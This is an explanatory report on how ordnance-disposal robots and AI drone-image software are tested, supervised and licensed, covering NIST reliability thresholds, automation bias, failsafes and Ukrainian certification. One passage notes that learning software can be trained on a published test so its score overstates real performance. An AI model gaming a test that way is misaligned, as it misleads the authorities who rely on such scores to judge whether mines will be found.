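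Each test method has an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a definition of a fault, such as a stuck vehicle or a software failure at the control unit. NIST's *Ground Tests* (2022) describes a dexterity task in which the robot pulls objects out of holes and puts them in a crate. The apparatus is a 120-centimetre length of timber with five holes, two of them at an angle. Each hole is 8 millimetres wide and holds an object on a 6-millimetre shaft. The operator usually has five or ten minutes. Testers then repeat the task with the timber higher or further away, in steps of 30 centimetres.

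The robot earns one point for pulling out an object and four more for placing it in the crate, up to 25 points in total. It may not pick up an object it has dropped. A robot that places three objects and drops two scores 17 points, while one that places three and leaves the other two alone scores 15. For ordnance, the second robot should rank higher, so an authority should ask for the number of drops as well as the score.

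NIST's usual threshold is 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A driving-test scoring sheet in NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) gives three ways to meet it: ten repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault, or 30 with three. Testers can continue to 20 or 30 repetitions if faults occur, which gives a weak robot extra chances to pass. A robot that completes exactly 80% of its attempts has an 11% chance of passing at ten repetitions and a 19.5% chance of passing at any of the three stages, which is still within the 20% that 80% confidence allows.

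A reliability of 80% is reasonable for climbing stairs, where the operator can try again, but far too low for carrying a live munition. NIST lets the sponsor of a test change the threshold. An authority could keep 80% for finishing the task and require a 99% chance of not disturbing the item, with 95% confidence. By the zero-miss rule used for detectors, that would take 299 attempts without a disturbance. Ten such attempts would demonstrate only a 74% chance of not disturbing the item, at the same confidence.

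### What the score includes

These tests measure the robot and its operator together. NIST uses expert operators supplied by the developer to record the best performance the robot can achieve. It then sets the expert's rate of work at 100% and scores other operators against it. In NIST's example, operators who score below 40% are novices and those who score 80% or more are experts. A robot's published reliability is therefore close to an upper limit, and the team that will use the robot should repeat the tests itself.

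NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, an undated set of slides, requires the operator to work out of sight and sound of the robot. Testers must also keep the robot in the same configuration for the whole series of tests. Otherwise, a manufacturer could fit a long arm for the reaching tests and remove it for the stairs.

Operators work more slowly when they cannot see the robot directly. In *Advancing teleoperation for legged manipulation with wearable motion capture* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024), 12 students and researchers controlled a four-legged robot with an arm in a simulated EOD task. Using a motion-capture suit, they averaged 84 seconds when they could see the robot directly and about 115 seconds when they relied on a headset. Damaging arm movements counted as failures, but the study compared the control methods by time and did not report lighter contacts with the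 target.

The tests are much less informative about a robot that chooses its own actions. NIST defines a response robot as a remotely operated extension of its operator. However, ASTM announced in 2016 that new methods would measure the "reliability of assistive and autonomous behaviors", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ASTM Increasing Response Robot Test Methods* (2016). A robot with an automatic grasp could attempt the task with the crate. Its score would show how well it picks up objects it should pick up, but the task gives no credit for recognising an object it should leave alone.

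NIST also publishes the design of the test apparatus and encourages practice, because the tests are "not intended to surprise anybody". This is fair to operators and makes robots easier to compare. But developers can train software that learns from examples on the test itself, and a high score may then be weak evidence of how well the robot performs on other objects.

Exercises with realistic scenarios are less predictable than controlled tests. At the National Robot Rodeo in August 2026, more than ten EOD teams tried equipment from a display of over 85 items, according to NSWC Indian Head Division (2026), the US Navy's centre for EOD technology. The teams' opinions influence what the armed services buy and are good evidence of whether a robot is practical to use, but a few runs per team are not enough to establish how often it fails.

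### Software that assists the operator

*Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah, 2020) used measures that suit ordnance better than time or points. The researchers counted how often a two-armed robot unintentionally touched the target object or moved it in ways the task's instructions did not call for, and how often the operator had to repeat a grasp. Twelve experienced operators, three of them professional EOD technicians, tried four methods of control. In one, the software proposed each movement, and the operator previewed it before approving or rejecting it.

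This method took about as long as direct control but led to fewer collisions and repeated grasps. It also removed the difference between operators with different backgrounds that appeared when they used the same screen without the proposals. But the researchers collected two successful trials of each task from every operator, with the objects always in the same positions, so the study does not show how often an attempt would fail in a new place.

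In *FC-EODR*, a paper published in 2023, ten people with no experience of ordnance-disposal robots used a robot arm for a precise cutting task, with one chance per attempt. They succeeded in 46% of attempts when they steered the arm directly with a virtual-reality controller, and in 71% when they selected the target on a 3D image and the software brought the tool into position. The researchers recorded five successes per person with each method, which implies about 59 failures in total with direct control and 20 with assistance.

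The improvement is large, but the two methods also used different cameras and hand controls, so the software may account for only part of it. Trained technicians would probably do better with both methods. Even so, a method that fails 29% of the time is far from safe for a task that allows only one attempt.

The same researchers measured how gently the robot carried an object. They set a limit of 2 metres per second squared on the gripper's acceleration, and found that a compliant arm, which gives way slightly under force, roughly halved the jolt when the vehicle hit an obstacle. The comparison is fair because each arm carried a sensor during the same drive, but it covers only one bump.

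### Success rates without an operator

Research on robots that handle ordnance by themselves is at an early stage. *Autonomous Mobile Manipulation for Safe and Efficient Landmine Disposal* (2025), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, sets out a theoretical framework for collecting mines. The main difficulties it lists are choosing where to grip, limiting the force, avoiding obstacles and coping with a partly hidden mine. The academy's follow-up poster, *Prior-Guided Grasp Admissibility for Safe Landmine Manipulation*, presented at a conference in June 2026, covers which grasps are acceptable.

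Johns Hopkins APL (2026), an American research laboratory, is working with the US Army and Navy on a prototype robot that would find explosive hazards on surfaces such as airfields, place a charge and continue its mission. The laboratory's announcement gives no success rates. In a 2018 test-tank experiment, an underwater arm completed a semi-automated grasp of a stand-in munition, according to SERDP-ESTCP, the US defence department's environmental research programmes.

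The closest reliability figures therefore come from robots that handle household objects and tools. In *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a robot for industrial inspection grasped a drill or a bottle in nine of ten trials. This result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the robot's true success rate is at least 61%. Under NIST's rules, the robot would have to complete ten more trials without a fault to pass.

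*A Multi-Task Grasp Detection Network Based on Global Channel–Spatial Attention Mechanism*, also from 2026, reports 76 successes in 80 grasps, which supports a claimed success rate of about 89%. The robot succeeded with 39 of 40 workshop tools and parts, the kind of object in its main dataset, and with 37 of 40 other everyday objects. A grasp counted only if the gripper reached the object without a collision, which is a sensible criterion for ordnance too. However, the trial ended after a short lift, so it did not test whether the robot could carry an object safely, as it would need to with a munition.

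More general software attempts longer tasks and fails more often. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports an average success rate of 63.3% on 12 pick-and-place tasks. When a grasp slipped, the robot tried again without being instructed to. Retrying is useful in a kitchen, but a robot that has just let a munition slip should stop and wait for a person to look.

Retries also inflate success rates. *Recova* (2026) tested robots on tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. At first they succeeded in 23.8% of trials. After training in which people took over during failures and demonstrated corrections, the rate rose to 77.5%, and adding skills for recovering from mistakes raised it to 87.5%. With ordnance, a mistake may cause an explosion before the robot can recover. The supplier should therefore report how often the robot finishes without a slip, a drop or unplanned contact.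 This kind of training depends on the robot making mistakes, so developers would have to use inert replicas.

A robot that usually succeeds at each step can still often fail at the whole task. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that opened doors, cleared an obstacle and searched rooms by running seven behaviours in sequence. If each behaviour succeeded 90% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The final demonstration succeeded, probably because the team had arranged and tested the starting conditions.

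A robot performing a five-step EOD task would need a success rate of about 99% at each step to reach 95% overall. Demonstrating this by testing each step separately takes almost 300 faultless repetitions per step, or nearly 1,500 in total. Testing the complete task takes only 59 faultless runs. It also exposes problems that occur between steps, such as a robot that grasps well but stops in the wrong place to start the grasp.

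Walking robots, such as the prototype Roger, can also fall. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reported that NASA's humanoid completed several bomb-disposal tasks, but warned that even infrequent falls could jeopardise a mission. Falls near the target should count as disturbances, even if the robot gets up and finishes the task.

An authority needs to know what counted as success for any of these figures. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) found that publications commonly give success rates with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the success criteria. They also recommend describing the failures. For robots that handle ordnance, a description of the failures may be more useful than the success rate.

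### Why newer munitions change the test

Newer fuzes weaken the old precaution of moving an item remotely before anyone approaches it, as Hewitson and Timtchenko warned.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that an item can still explode when someone approaches, and r the chance that moving such an item sets it off at once. If the robot moves the item and nothing happens, then

chance that it is still dangerous = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

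Suppose, as an invented example, that an item has a 10% chance of being dangerous before a robot moves it. If movement sets off 95% of dangerous items, an item that doesn't go off when moved still has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. If movement sets off only 40%, that chance is about 6%, or 11 times as high, even though the robot has performed equally well in both cases. With a new type of device, nobody knows what percentage movement would set off.

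Hewitson and Timtchenko add that checking whether a device is safe may require intrusive work that can detonate it. They expect suitable precautions to cause long delays and higher costs. Their commentary refers to high losses among military disposal teams but gives no casualty figures. The old precaution is still likely to be more informative in a minefield from the 1980s than near a recent front line in Ukraine.

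They see more promise in drones and machine vision that could identify a threat before anyone goes near it. But some of the devices they describe are old munitions with new components, so software that correctly names the munition from a photograph could give a team false confidence about how the device will behave.

### Putting unfamiliar objects in the test

Testers should mix ordinary inert munitions with replicas that neither the operator nor the developer has seen, because tests that use only predictable objects do not show how a robot will react to unexpected behavior. Some replicas could shift their weight or break apart in the gripper. Others could look like a familiar type but respond differently, or signal a simulated explosion some time after the robot has put them down. Sensors inside the replicas can record every knock, tilt and jolt.

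EOD specialists should decide the correct response to each object before the trial. Often the robot should stop, withdraw if that is safe, and alert the operator. A robot that always stopped would pass all of these cases but be useless, so the score must also include ordinary objects it should handle. For a remotely operated robot, the same test shows whether the operator notices the strange behaviour through the cameras. It does not determine who may then authorise the next action, which is a separate decision.

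If the robot responds correctly to 29 different unfamiliar objects, the result supports a 90% chance that it will respond correctly to others chosen in the same way. Using one unfamiliar object 29 times would be much weaker evidence, because the object is unfamiliar only on the first attempt. Testers should keep the objects secret, replace them between trials and add new ones when field teams report new devices.

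Testers can build replicas only of devices that someone has already imagined. Even after a robot has passed its tests, its team should treat any item the robot has moved without an explosion as live.

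## Dividing decisions between machine and operator

A search and disposal task involves at least five decisions: where to search, what counts as a detection, whether to dismiss a detection, when to move or destroy an object, and when to declare the ground finished. A designer can leave each decision to a person, have software propose an answer for a person to confirm, or let the machine act while a person monitors it and can intervene. The last design is called supervised autonomy.

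| Decision | Person decides | Machine proposes, person confirms | Machine decides, person may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search | Surveyor draws the area and lanes | Software suggests lanes from maps and past finds | Robot changes its route as it works |
| What counts as a detection | Operator hears every signal or views every photograph | Software marks likely items; analyst checks the marks | Marks go straight onto the hazard map |
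| Whether to dismiss a detection | Deminer or analyst examines it | Software recommends dismissal and shows its data | Software deletes it unless someone objects |
| When to move or destroy an object | Technician controls the arm or places the charge | Software plans a movement; technician approves it | Arm starts moving; technician can halt it |
| When to declare ground finished | Supervisor checks the ground and signs | Software lists ground that meets the criteria | Software changes the status on the map |

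The power to stop a robot is useful only if the supervisor has the information and time to use it. Supervisors have both when a robot changes its route, because the new route appears on the map and the robot can go back to anything it skipped. Supervised autonomy is therefore reasonable for routes inside a boundary that a person has drawn. It is also reasonable for adding marks to the hazard map, since a wrong mark leads only to an unnecessary visit.

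A supervisor cannot object when the machine dismisses a signal the supervisor never saw. When supervising a robot arm, the problem is a lack of time to intervene. If a technician takes one second to react and the radio link adds half a second, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 15 centimetres before it stops. It is much safer for the technician to approve each movement in advance. In the experiment by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, this took expert operators about as long as direct control.

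The supervisor has plenty of time to question a machine's claim that ground is finished, but may have nothing to check it against except a map from the same machine. Software can compare the search records with the criteria for release. Under *Technical Note 07.11/03*, the national authority should set those criteria. A person should sign off only after an independent check of the ground.

### Software may add a hazard, but only a person may remove one

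These differences suggest a rule that software may add a suspected hazard to the map, but only a person may remove one. When software wrongly adds a hazard, somebody investigates and finds the mistake, but if it wrongly removes one, probably nobody will look there again until the land is in use.

The rule is more a design principle than an established policy, and the closest published statements cover only part of it. *Global SOPs*, a set of generic procedures for demining organisations, warns that land is not proven free of hazards just because a machine set off no explosions there. It also forbids recording ground as cleared after machine work alone. John Fardoulis, whose project used drones with thermal cameras to find more than 2,000 mines in Chad, says in GICHD's *The Use of Remote Sensing and Artificial Intelligence in the Mine Action* (2021) that it is acceptable for the cameras to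 miss some mines because they are a survey tool and not a substitute for demining. Both sources limit what people may conclude when a machine finds nothing, but neither covers software that deletes an individual detection.

Current practice also tends to go against the rule. GICHD's 2026 research agenda lists the quick dismissal of "visual noise from non-targets" as an advantage of AI image analysis. According to UNMAS, a side event at the April 2026 meeting in Geneva promoted technology as "a consultant to human judgement", which fits the rule but leaves open which decisions the technology may make.

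The rule prevents software from overruling a detection that is already on the map, but it does not cover mines that the software never marks. Setting a detection threshold in effect dismisses, in advance, every object that scores below it. An operator could follow the rule and still miss most of the mines by setting the threshold too high.

The rule should therefore also require the authority to approve the threshold and people to regularly examine a random sample of what the software left unmarked. If a survey produces 10,000 unmarked photographs and an analyst checks 300 of them and finds no ordnance, then by the zero-miss rule the analyst can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unmarked photographs contain a visible item. Such a check can expose a badly failing detector, but it cannot justify cancelling the land, because about 100 photographs could still contain a visible item.

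### How analysts review drone images in Ukraine

Norwegian People's Aid has used this kind of software in Ukraine since December 2023. Before that, Htut writes, staff went through each stitched aerial image frame by frame and marked every suspected item themselves. Now they upload the photographs to SpotlightAI, which proposes points where it has found surface ordnance. A person marks each point as "confirmed", "suspect" or "removed". The team can then export the points, with their coordinates and a picture of each, to the mapping software it uses to draw hazardous areas.

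This follows the asymmetric rule for everything the software proposes, because only a person can remove a point. The "suspect" option lets an analyst pass a doubtful object to somebody else instead of guessing. By October 2025 the charity had confirmed over 17,625 points, or about one for every 57 images.

Htut does not say how many points analysts removed, which would show how much of their work is rejecting false alarms. Htut also does not say whether anyone still looks through the images without proposals. This second omission matters more, because checking the proposals does not reveal what the software missed.

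Gasser (2024), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, urges the sector to reject AI for detecting individual mines until extensive research proves it reliable. Part of this case rests on a test in which chatbots gave false but plausible answers 3% to 16% of the time, which is weak evidence about software that draws boxes on photographs. Gasser's objection that such systems leave no audit trail after a serious error is stronger, but operators can partly meet it. If they keep the photograph, the software version, the threshold, the score and the name of whoever removed a point, an investigator can establish at which step a mine was missed, but may still be unable to explain why the software gave it a low score.

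### A thousand flags and ten real items

Suppose the software flags 1,000 objects, of which ten are real ordnance. An analyst who dismissed every flag as a false alarm would be right 99% of the time but would miss all ten real items. This proportion is realistic. According to GICHD, metal detectors produce up to 100 false alarms for each real item, and detectors that also use radar produce 100 to 1,000 per mine in unfavourable soils.

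People also search less well when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, published in Nature in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in computer images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. If an analyst misses 30% of the real items and wrongly keeps 5% of the false alarms, the thousand flags divide like this:

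| | Confirmed or suspect | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ordnance | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

A team that visits the 57 remaining places will find ordnance at about one in eight. The other three items are among the 943 removed flags, so each removed flag has about a 0.3% chance of marking ordnance. Visiting all 943 would be worthwhile only if missing an item were more than about 300 times as bad as a needless visit. Many people would say it is, at least for land that nobody else will search.

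If a second analyst reviewed the removed flags and missed 30% of the real items, independently of the first analyst's errors, about one real item would remain undetected. In practice, the second review will probably achieve less, because an item that one analyst finds hard to see will often be hard for the other too.

The effect may differ between student volunteers and mine analysts, and later experiments disagree about how far it extends. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that it almost disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe found that even with the chance to correct themselves, people still missed many rare targets in more complex images resembling baggage X-rays. Aerial photographs of grass and rubble are more like the baggage images, so an undo button for the last decision is inexpensive and worth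 having but unlikely to solve the problem.

Airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that their staff examine. An operator could add 100 flags of known mines to the thousand flags, which would raise the share of real targets from 1% to 10%. In Wolfe's first experiment, a change of that size reduced misses from 30% to 16%. The inserted flags would also measure the analyst's miss rate that day, but someone must delete them before the team draws its map.

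### When people trust the software too much

An analyst who looks at every photograph may still be influenced by the software's marks. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a usually reliable automated aid. When the aid failed to announce events, volunteers using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for volunteers without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, volunteers followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

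In the earlier example, the software marked 70 of 100 visible mines. If the simulator's figures applied, an analyst without the software would find about 29 of the 30 it missed, and an analyst who saw its marks on the screen would find about 18. A flight simulator is very different from a desk in a survey office, so the true loss may be much smaller or larger. An authority could measure it by giving two groups of analysts the same photographs of a seeded field and showing the software's marks to only one group.

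To reduce this effect, an analyst can search the plain photographs first and then see the software's marks. The software then adds detections without making the analyst's own search less thorough, but it saves little time. Reviewing only the marks may be good enough for directing survey teams. An operator that wants to cancel land because the software marked nothing there should have to do the full search.

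### How many robots one person can supervise

If a robot works for a time T before it needs attention, and each intervention takes a time I, one person can in theory look after

number of robots = 1 + T / I

If each robot works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator could handle six, but only if the operator is busy every minute and no two robots need help at the same time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance fell significantly with 16 missiles, and they suggested that operators should be busy no more than about 70% of the time. Each robot in the example takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so this lowers the limit from six robots to four.

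More false alarms further reduce the number of robots one operator can supervise. If each robot needs help after four minutes instead of ten, it takes up a third of the operator's time, and the limit is two. An authority should set the limit from a trial on ground with realistic amounts of scrap, because a demonstration on clean soil will give too high a number.

The number of robots one operator can supervise also depends on whether the robots need approval to act. When the operator is busy, four robots that stop and wait for approval lose only time, but four that carry on unless stopped are dangerous, because the operator can watch each one for only a quarter of the time. *Global SOPs* requires a mechanical team leader to be on site and in control whenever a demining machine works in a potentially hazardous area, which would rule out supervising several distant sites from one office.

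### When the link, the position or the confidence fails

The operator must also set in advance what a machine does when nobody can reach it or its data become unreliable. Existing safety rules are only partly useful here. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery safety requirements for remote operator control systems* excludes autonomous control. The Government of British Columbia's *Hazard alert remote controlled mobile equipment in mines*, which concerns mineral mines, describes a device that stops a tracked machine when the operator's controls return to neutral. Tilting the transmitter by more than 8.5 degrees also stops the machine, which would help if the operator fell.

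These devices depend on someone holding the controls. A robot that follows waypoints works with its controls in neutral, so it needs a different trigger. For example, the control station could send a signal every second, and the robot would stop if the signal didn't arrive. The table gives a possible specification.

| Event | What the machine does | What the map shows | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
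| Lost link | Vehicle stops its wheels and tool; drone hovers, then flies an approved route back | Ground covered since the last contact is unsearched until someone checks the stored data | Operator, from behind the stopping point |
| Lost position | Vehicle stops; pilot flies the drone out by camera | Everything since the last reliable position is unsearched | Operator, after a check against a surveyed mark |
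| Low confidence about the ground | Finishes the lane if the route is otherwise safe | The patch is unsearched | Supervisor, who sends another sensor or a deminer |
| Low confidence about an object | Stops at a distance; an arm already holding an item keeps still and keeps its grip | A new suspected hazard | EOD technician |

A machine never stops instantly. A flail that advances 15 metres a minute and waits two seconds before treating the link as lost travels another 50 centimetres in that time. A positioning fault may start before the alarm. If a robot moving at half a metre per second takes ten seconds to notice the fault, it has recorded five metres of its lane in the wrong place. The stretch treated as unsearched must therefore begin at the last reliable position, not where the robot stopped.

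Cutting the power can be the wrong way to stop a robot arm. If losing the link cuts the power, a gripper that opens without power would drop the munition it was holding, so the tests should include a power cut while the robot is holding a replica.

A robot that returns automatically needs a safe destination as well as a safe route, because driving back to the control post could bring a live device to its operator. *Global SOPs* requires a machine that has processed suspected ground to go straight to an inspection area, where a deminer in protective equipment checks it for explosive devices.

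### Recovering a stranded machine

Stopping is usually the safest immediate response, but if the robot cannot restart, somebody has to recover it from the minefield. If a robot stops 20 times a day and 1% of the stops leave it stranded, it will need recovery about once every five working days. At 0.1%, it will need recovery about once every 50. An authority should ask how often stops leave a robot stranded as well as how often it stops, because a robot set to stop very readily may shift some of the risk from farmers to the deminers who recover it.

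A robot that stops where it loses its signal will stay out of contact. Letting it reverse a few metres along its own track, to the last point with a good link, would avoid many recoveries. The track may still be unsafe, because a mine may not go off on the first pass, but reversing puts only the robot at risk. A robot carrying ordnance should hold still instead.

*Global SOPs* forbids anyone to walk in a machine's tracks unless the task plan indicates that the area has no devices sensitive to pressure, touch or movement. According to GICHD's (2009) handbook on mechanical demining, teams normally clear a safe path to the machine, attach a wire to it and tow it out. If the robot is 50 metres inside the field and the path is two metres wide, they must clear 100 square metres, which would take one deminer five days at an assumed 20 square metres a day. The deminer may also have to dig by hand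 to investigate detector signals, the step in which most demining accidents happen.

Towing needs equipment that a small programme may not have. The recovery vehicle should normally weigh twice as much as the machine, unless the team can use snatch blocks, which are pulleys that multiply the pull. Dropla's 600-kilogram Mjølner-1 would need a vehicle of about 1.2 tonnes, and the 40-tonne ScanJack one of 80 tonnes. Some machines can pull themselves out with their own winch. GICHD advises authorities to check that a suitable recovery vehicle is available before they accredit a machine, and operators to practise recovery regularly. In a realistic drill, someone would switch off the robot at the far end of a lane without warning the team.

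Disposal robots can get stuck on much smaller obstacles. GICHD's guide to clearing improvised devices describes a technician who walks up to lift a robot over an obstruction, then returns to the control post to continue remotely. The technician has then made part of the approach the robot was meant to replace. A trial should count every such approach as a failure of remote operation, even if the robot later completes the task.

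Sometimes the best choice is to leave the machine where it is. If deminers are going to clear the whole field anyway, a small robot like NEO-1 can wait until they reach it, although some search time will be lost. An expensive machine creates pressure to recover it sooner. The task plan should therefore name the person who may approve a recovery, and that person should not be responsible for the robot's budget or the clearance schedule.

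## Accrediting the system and its operator

A rule about who may restart or recover a robot binds a team only once it is part of the operator's approved procedures. The national authority approves those procedures when it accredits the operator. The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) describe how to accredit operators, but nobody issues IMAS certificates for robots, so a supplier who calls a machine "IMAS certified" is mistaken.

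IMAS 07.30 covers the accreditation of organisations. An authority first recognises that an organisation can plan and manage mine action (organisational accreditation), and then that it can carry out particular activities (operational accreditation). The IMAS 03 series covers the procurement, research and testing of equipment. A trial that follows this series gives buyers and authorities evidence about the equipment, but it does not grant a licence. Even for organisations, Hewitson found it unclear who is authorised to call them "IMAS compliant".

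Some states certify the machine as well as accrediting its operator, so a robot may need two approvals. Neither can replace the other, because a certified flail is dangerous if its team skips the follow-on search, and an experienced charity can buy a drone that misses most mines.

### From application to licence

The process starts with an application that names the activities the operator wants to carry out. In Afghanistan, a new organisation first needed a business licence and government approval as a newcomer to mine action, according to the Government of Afghanistan's *Accreditation process* (2012). Ukrainian operators apply online and sign electronically, according to UNDP's *Ukraine launches digital certification for mine action operators on Diia Portal*. An application that involves a robot should also state which decisions will depend on the robot's results. "Drone survey" is too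 vague, because the results could be used to direct survey teams or to cancel land.

The next step is the document review. Afghanistan's accreditation board did a desk review of an organisation's operational documents before going further. For a robot, the file should include every trial report, the software version and its settings, the sites in the training data, and the plan for recovering a stranded machine.

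The authority then needs an equipment test. It can run one itself or accept another organization's, provided that the ordnance, soil and vegetation in the test match those where the machine will work. A foreign certificate may save months, but an authority should read the test report before relying on the certificate.

During the on-site assessment, inspectors watch the team do the whole job. For a drone survey, this means planning the flight, flying, analysing the photographs, drawing the map and guiding a deminer to a marked point. The team should be the people who will do the work, not the manufacturer's engineers. Inspectors can also cut the radio link without warning and check whether the team treats the right stretch of ground as unsearched.

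A licence should cover only what the operator has demonstrated. The Ukrainian defence ministry's January 2024 list of certified operators shows separate certificates for each activity. The company Demining Solutions, for example, had five-year certificates for survey and manual clearance, but its certificate for destroying ordnance lasted three years and its certificate for risk education one year. A drone licence for the wheat field might name the software version, camera and maximum flight height, and allow flights only over stubble. It might also let the operator use the results to direct survey teams but not to cancel land.

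At renewal, the authority should review what happened in the field as well as the paperwork. It should also state in advance the grounds for suspending the licence, such as an unreported software change or a mine that the machine missed but should have found. Otherwise, it will have to make that decision while an operator with idle staff is asking to resume work.

### How Ukraine certifies machines

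In March 2024, Ukraine's government made certification mandatory for demining machines and detectors through Resolution 271. The defence ministry's State Scientific Research Institute for Armament and Military Equipment Testing and Certification was the certifying body. The rule began as a two-year pilot and did not restrict equipment already in use, according to the Danish Refugee Council's *Government Initiatives on Humanitarian Demining of Agricultural Land*. The pilot was due to end in March 2026, so a supplier with a later certificate should be able to say which rule it was issued under.

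The main requirements for humanitarian equipment are:

| Equipment | Blast or weather resistance | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that destroy ordnance | Chassis withstands at least 0.57 kg of TNT under the tool (light), 6 kg (medium) or 8 kg (heavy) | Destroys or removes all the types its maker declares, at different depths and in different soils |
| Machines that prepare ground | Same charges for each weight class | Cuts vegetation or works the soil |
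| Detectors | Casing withstands splashing | Detects a TM-62M anti-tank mine and a PMN-2 antipersonnel mine at a depth of at least 15 cm |

For machines, the resolution refers to a test protocol with the same date as CEN's 2009 procedure. It sets no minimum detection probability or maximum false alarm rate for detectors, so a detector could meet the 15-centimetre requirement and still be unsuitable for the wheat field, which needs 98% detection down to 30 centimetres.

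The resolution does not mention software, artificial intelligence or drones. If a supplier argued that an image detector counts as "equipment for detecting explosive ordnance", the detector would have to find a mine under 15 centimetres of soil, which no ordinary camera can do. The resolution also has no test for a humanitarian robot that loses its radio link or drives itself, though it requires military remote-controlled machines to work from at least 800 metres away.

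The institute has five working days to review an application, 30 to select samples once the contract is signed, seven to analyse the results and five to approve the decision. That adds up to 47 working days, or more than nine weeks, if it uses all the time allowed. The tests take additional time and have no deadline.

The process can be faster. The first machine tested under the resolution was the MV-4, a light remote-controlled flail. According to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine, testers ran it on sand, gravel and black soil and in dense vegetation, and set off charges of about 600 grams of TNT. Its certificate took effect on 8 May 2024, two months after the government adopted the resolution.

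The institute's *List of Certificates Issued by the State Scientific Research Institute* has 30 entries from September 2023 to April 2025. Twenty are for machines or their attachments, four for metal detectors, four for protective clothing and visors, and two for shelters. Several of the machines are remote-controlled, but no entry names a drone or detection software. Operators in Ukraine were already using drones widely for survey by then, and without a state test of the equipment, the results depended on the operators' competence.

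The DOK-ING MV-10 appears four times in eight months, which suggests that some certificates cover particular machines or batches. The institute's *Certification Schemes for Defense Products* allows such certificates. It limits batch certificates to one year, and series-production certificates to one or two years, depending on whether inspectors visit the factory. A buyer should check that the certificate covers the machine on offer and has not expired.

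More recent approvals do not appear on the list. The Vormela, a Ukrainian machine, received its certificate in February 2026 after tests of soil processing, vegetation cutting and blast resistance (UACHD, *Ukrainian demining machine UDM VORMELA received a compliance certificate*, 2026). Its developers say it can clear 1,500 to 2,500 square metres an hour (Konyk, *New UDM VORMELA humanitarian demining machine has been developed and certified*, 2026). Neither account gives the share of test targets the machine destroyed. Under Resolution 271, the test report must record the measured results and the applicant receives a copy, so a buyer can ask the manufacturer for the report.

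Ukraine had 294 demining vehicles at the end of 2025 and nine more in certification, according to the Odessa Journal. UACHD reports that the government now also lets accredited private bodies certify machines, to shorten the wait for certification. This should help small manufacturers, but manufacturers that can choose their certifier may look for the most lenient one. Publishing the test results would make lenient certification harder to hide.

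### Who certifies the operators

Ukrainian operators are certified separately, in a process that includes visits to see teams at work. Ukraine had 133 certified operators on 30 June 2026, some of them certified only for activities such as risk education, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026).

Mine Action Review also lists 13 institutions that can both train and certify deminers. One belongs to Military Unit A2641, which certifies operators too, under a procedure from February 2026. The unit may therefore assess an operator whose deminers it trained. Few other qualified people may be available in wartime, but an outside examiner could at least mark a sample of the tests.

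LMAC's *Guide for the Accreditation of Mine Action Implementing Agencies* (2023) requires the mine action centre to accept an operator's procedures before the operator may work in Lebanon. This approach could cover a drone or its software without a new category of equipment, because the operator has to explain how it will use them. But well-written procedures can hide a poor detector, so the centre would still need a blind test. Ukraine's system, by contrast, tests machines thoroughly for blast resistance but has no category for software that interprets photographs.

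### Dogs as a precedent

Authorities already license mine detection dogs, although nobody can inspect how a dog detects explosive or find out why it ignored a patch of ground. The dog signals a find by sitting or lying down. IMAS 09.42 requires the dog and its handler to take a test together. The test is blind, so the handler cannot give the dog hints, even unintentionally. The team must repeat the test at intervals because a dog's health, training and motivation change.

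The same method suits image software and its analyst. The authority needs to know how many mines the software and analyst find together, but it does not need to understand every calculation in the model. Ukraine is preparing its own standard for detection dogs, and the drafters had submitted it for final review by June 2026.

A single dog test proves little. If a team finds all eight targets (an illustrative number), the result supports a detection probability of only at least 69% under the zero-miss rule. Six such tests over three years, with 48 targets and no misses, would raise this lower bound to 94% if the dog had not changed in the meantime. With software, an update can make all the earlier results irrelevant.

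Drones also differ from dogs in that many can run copies of the same software. If two dogs each miss 5% of mines and their errors are independent, together they will miss 0.25% of the mines in a field they both search. Two drones with the same software may both miss nearly the same 5%, because they share a detection model. A fault in a widely used detector could therefore affect land in several countries, whereas a fault in one dog affects only the land it has searched.

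Suspending a licence is also harder for software than for a dog, because withdrawing a software version may stop every survey team at once, while the rest of a programme can continue without one dog. The authority should therefore require operators to keep an alternative ready, such as staff who can analyse the photographs by eye.

Software is in some ways easier to test than a dog. Testers can run a frozen version on 10,000 stored photographs overnight, then change one setting and run it again. The software does not get tired or learn the layout of the test field. An authority that tests software only as it would test a dog would miss these advantages.

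### What drone survey still lacks

In April 2026, Rabie Al Jawashi had three open questions about drone survey: how to accredit it, how much training it requires and whether it can be used on its own. UNMAS reports that small operators like his depend on the GICHD for guidance on these questions. National authorities can partly answer each one without waiting for new international rules.

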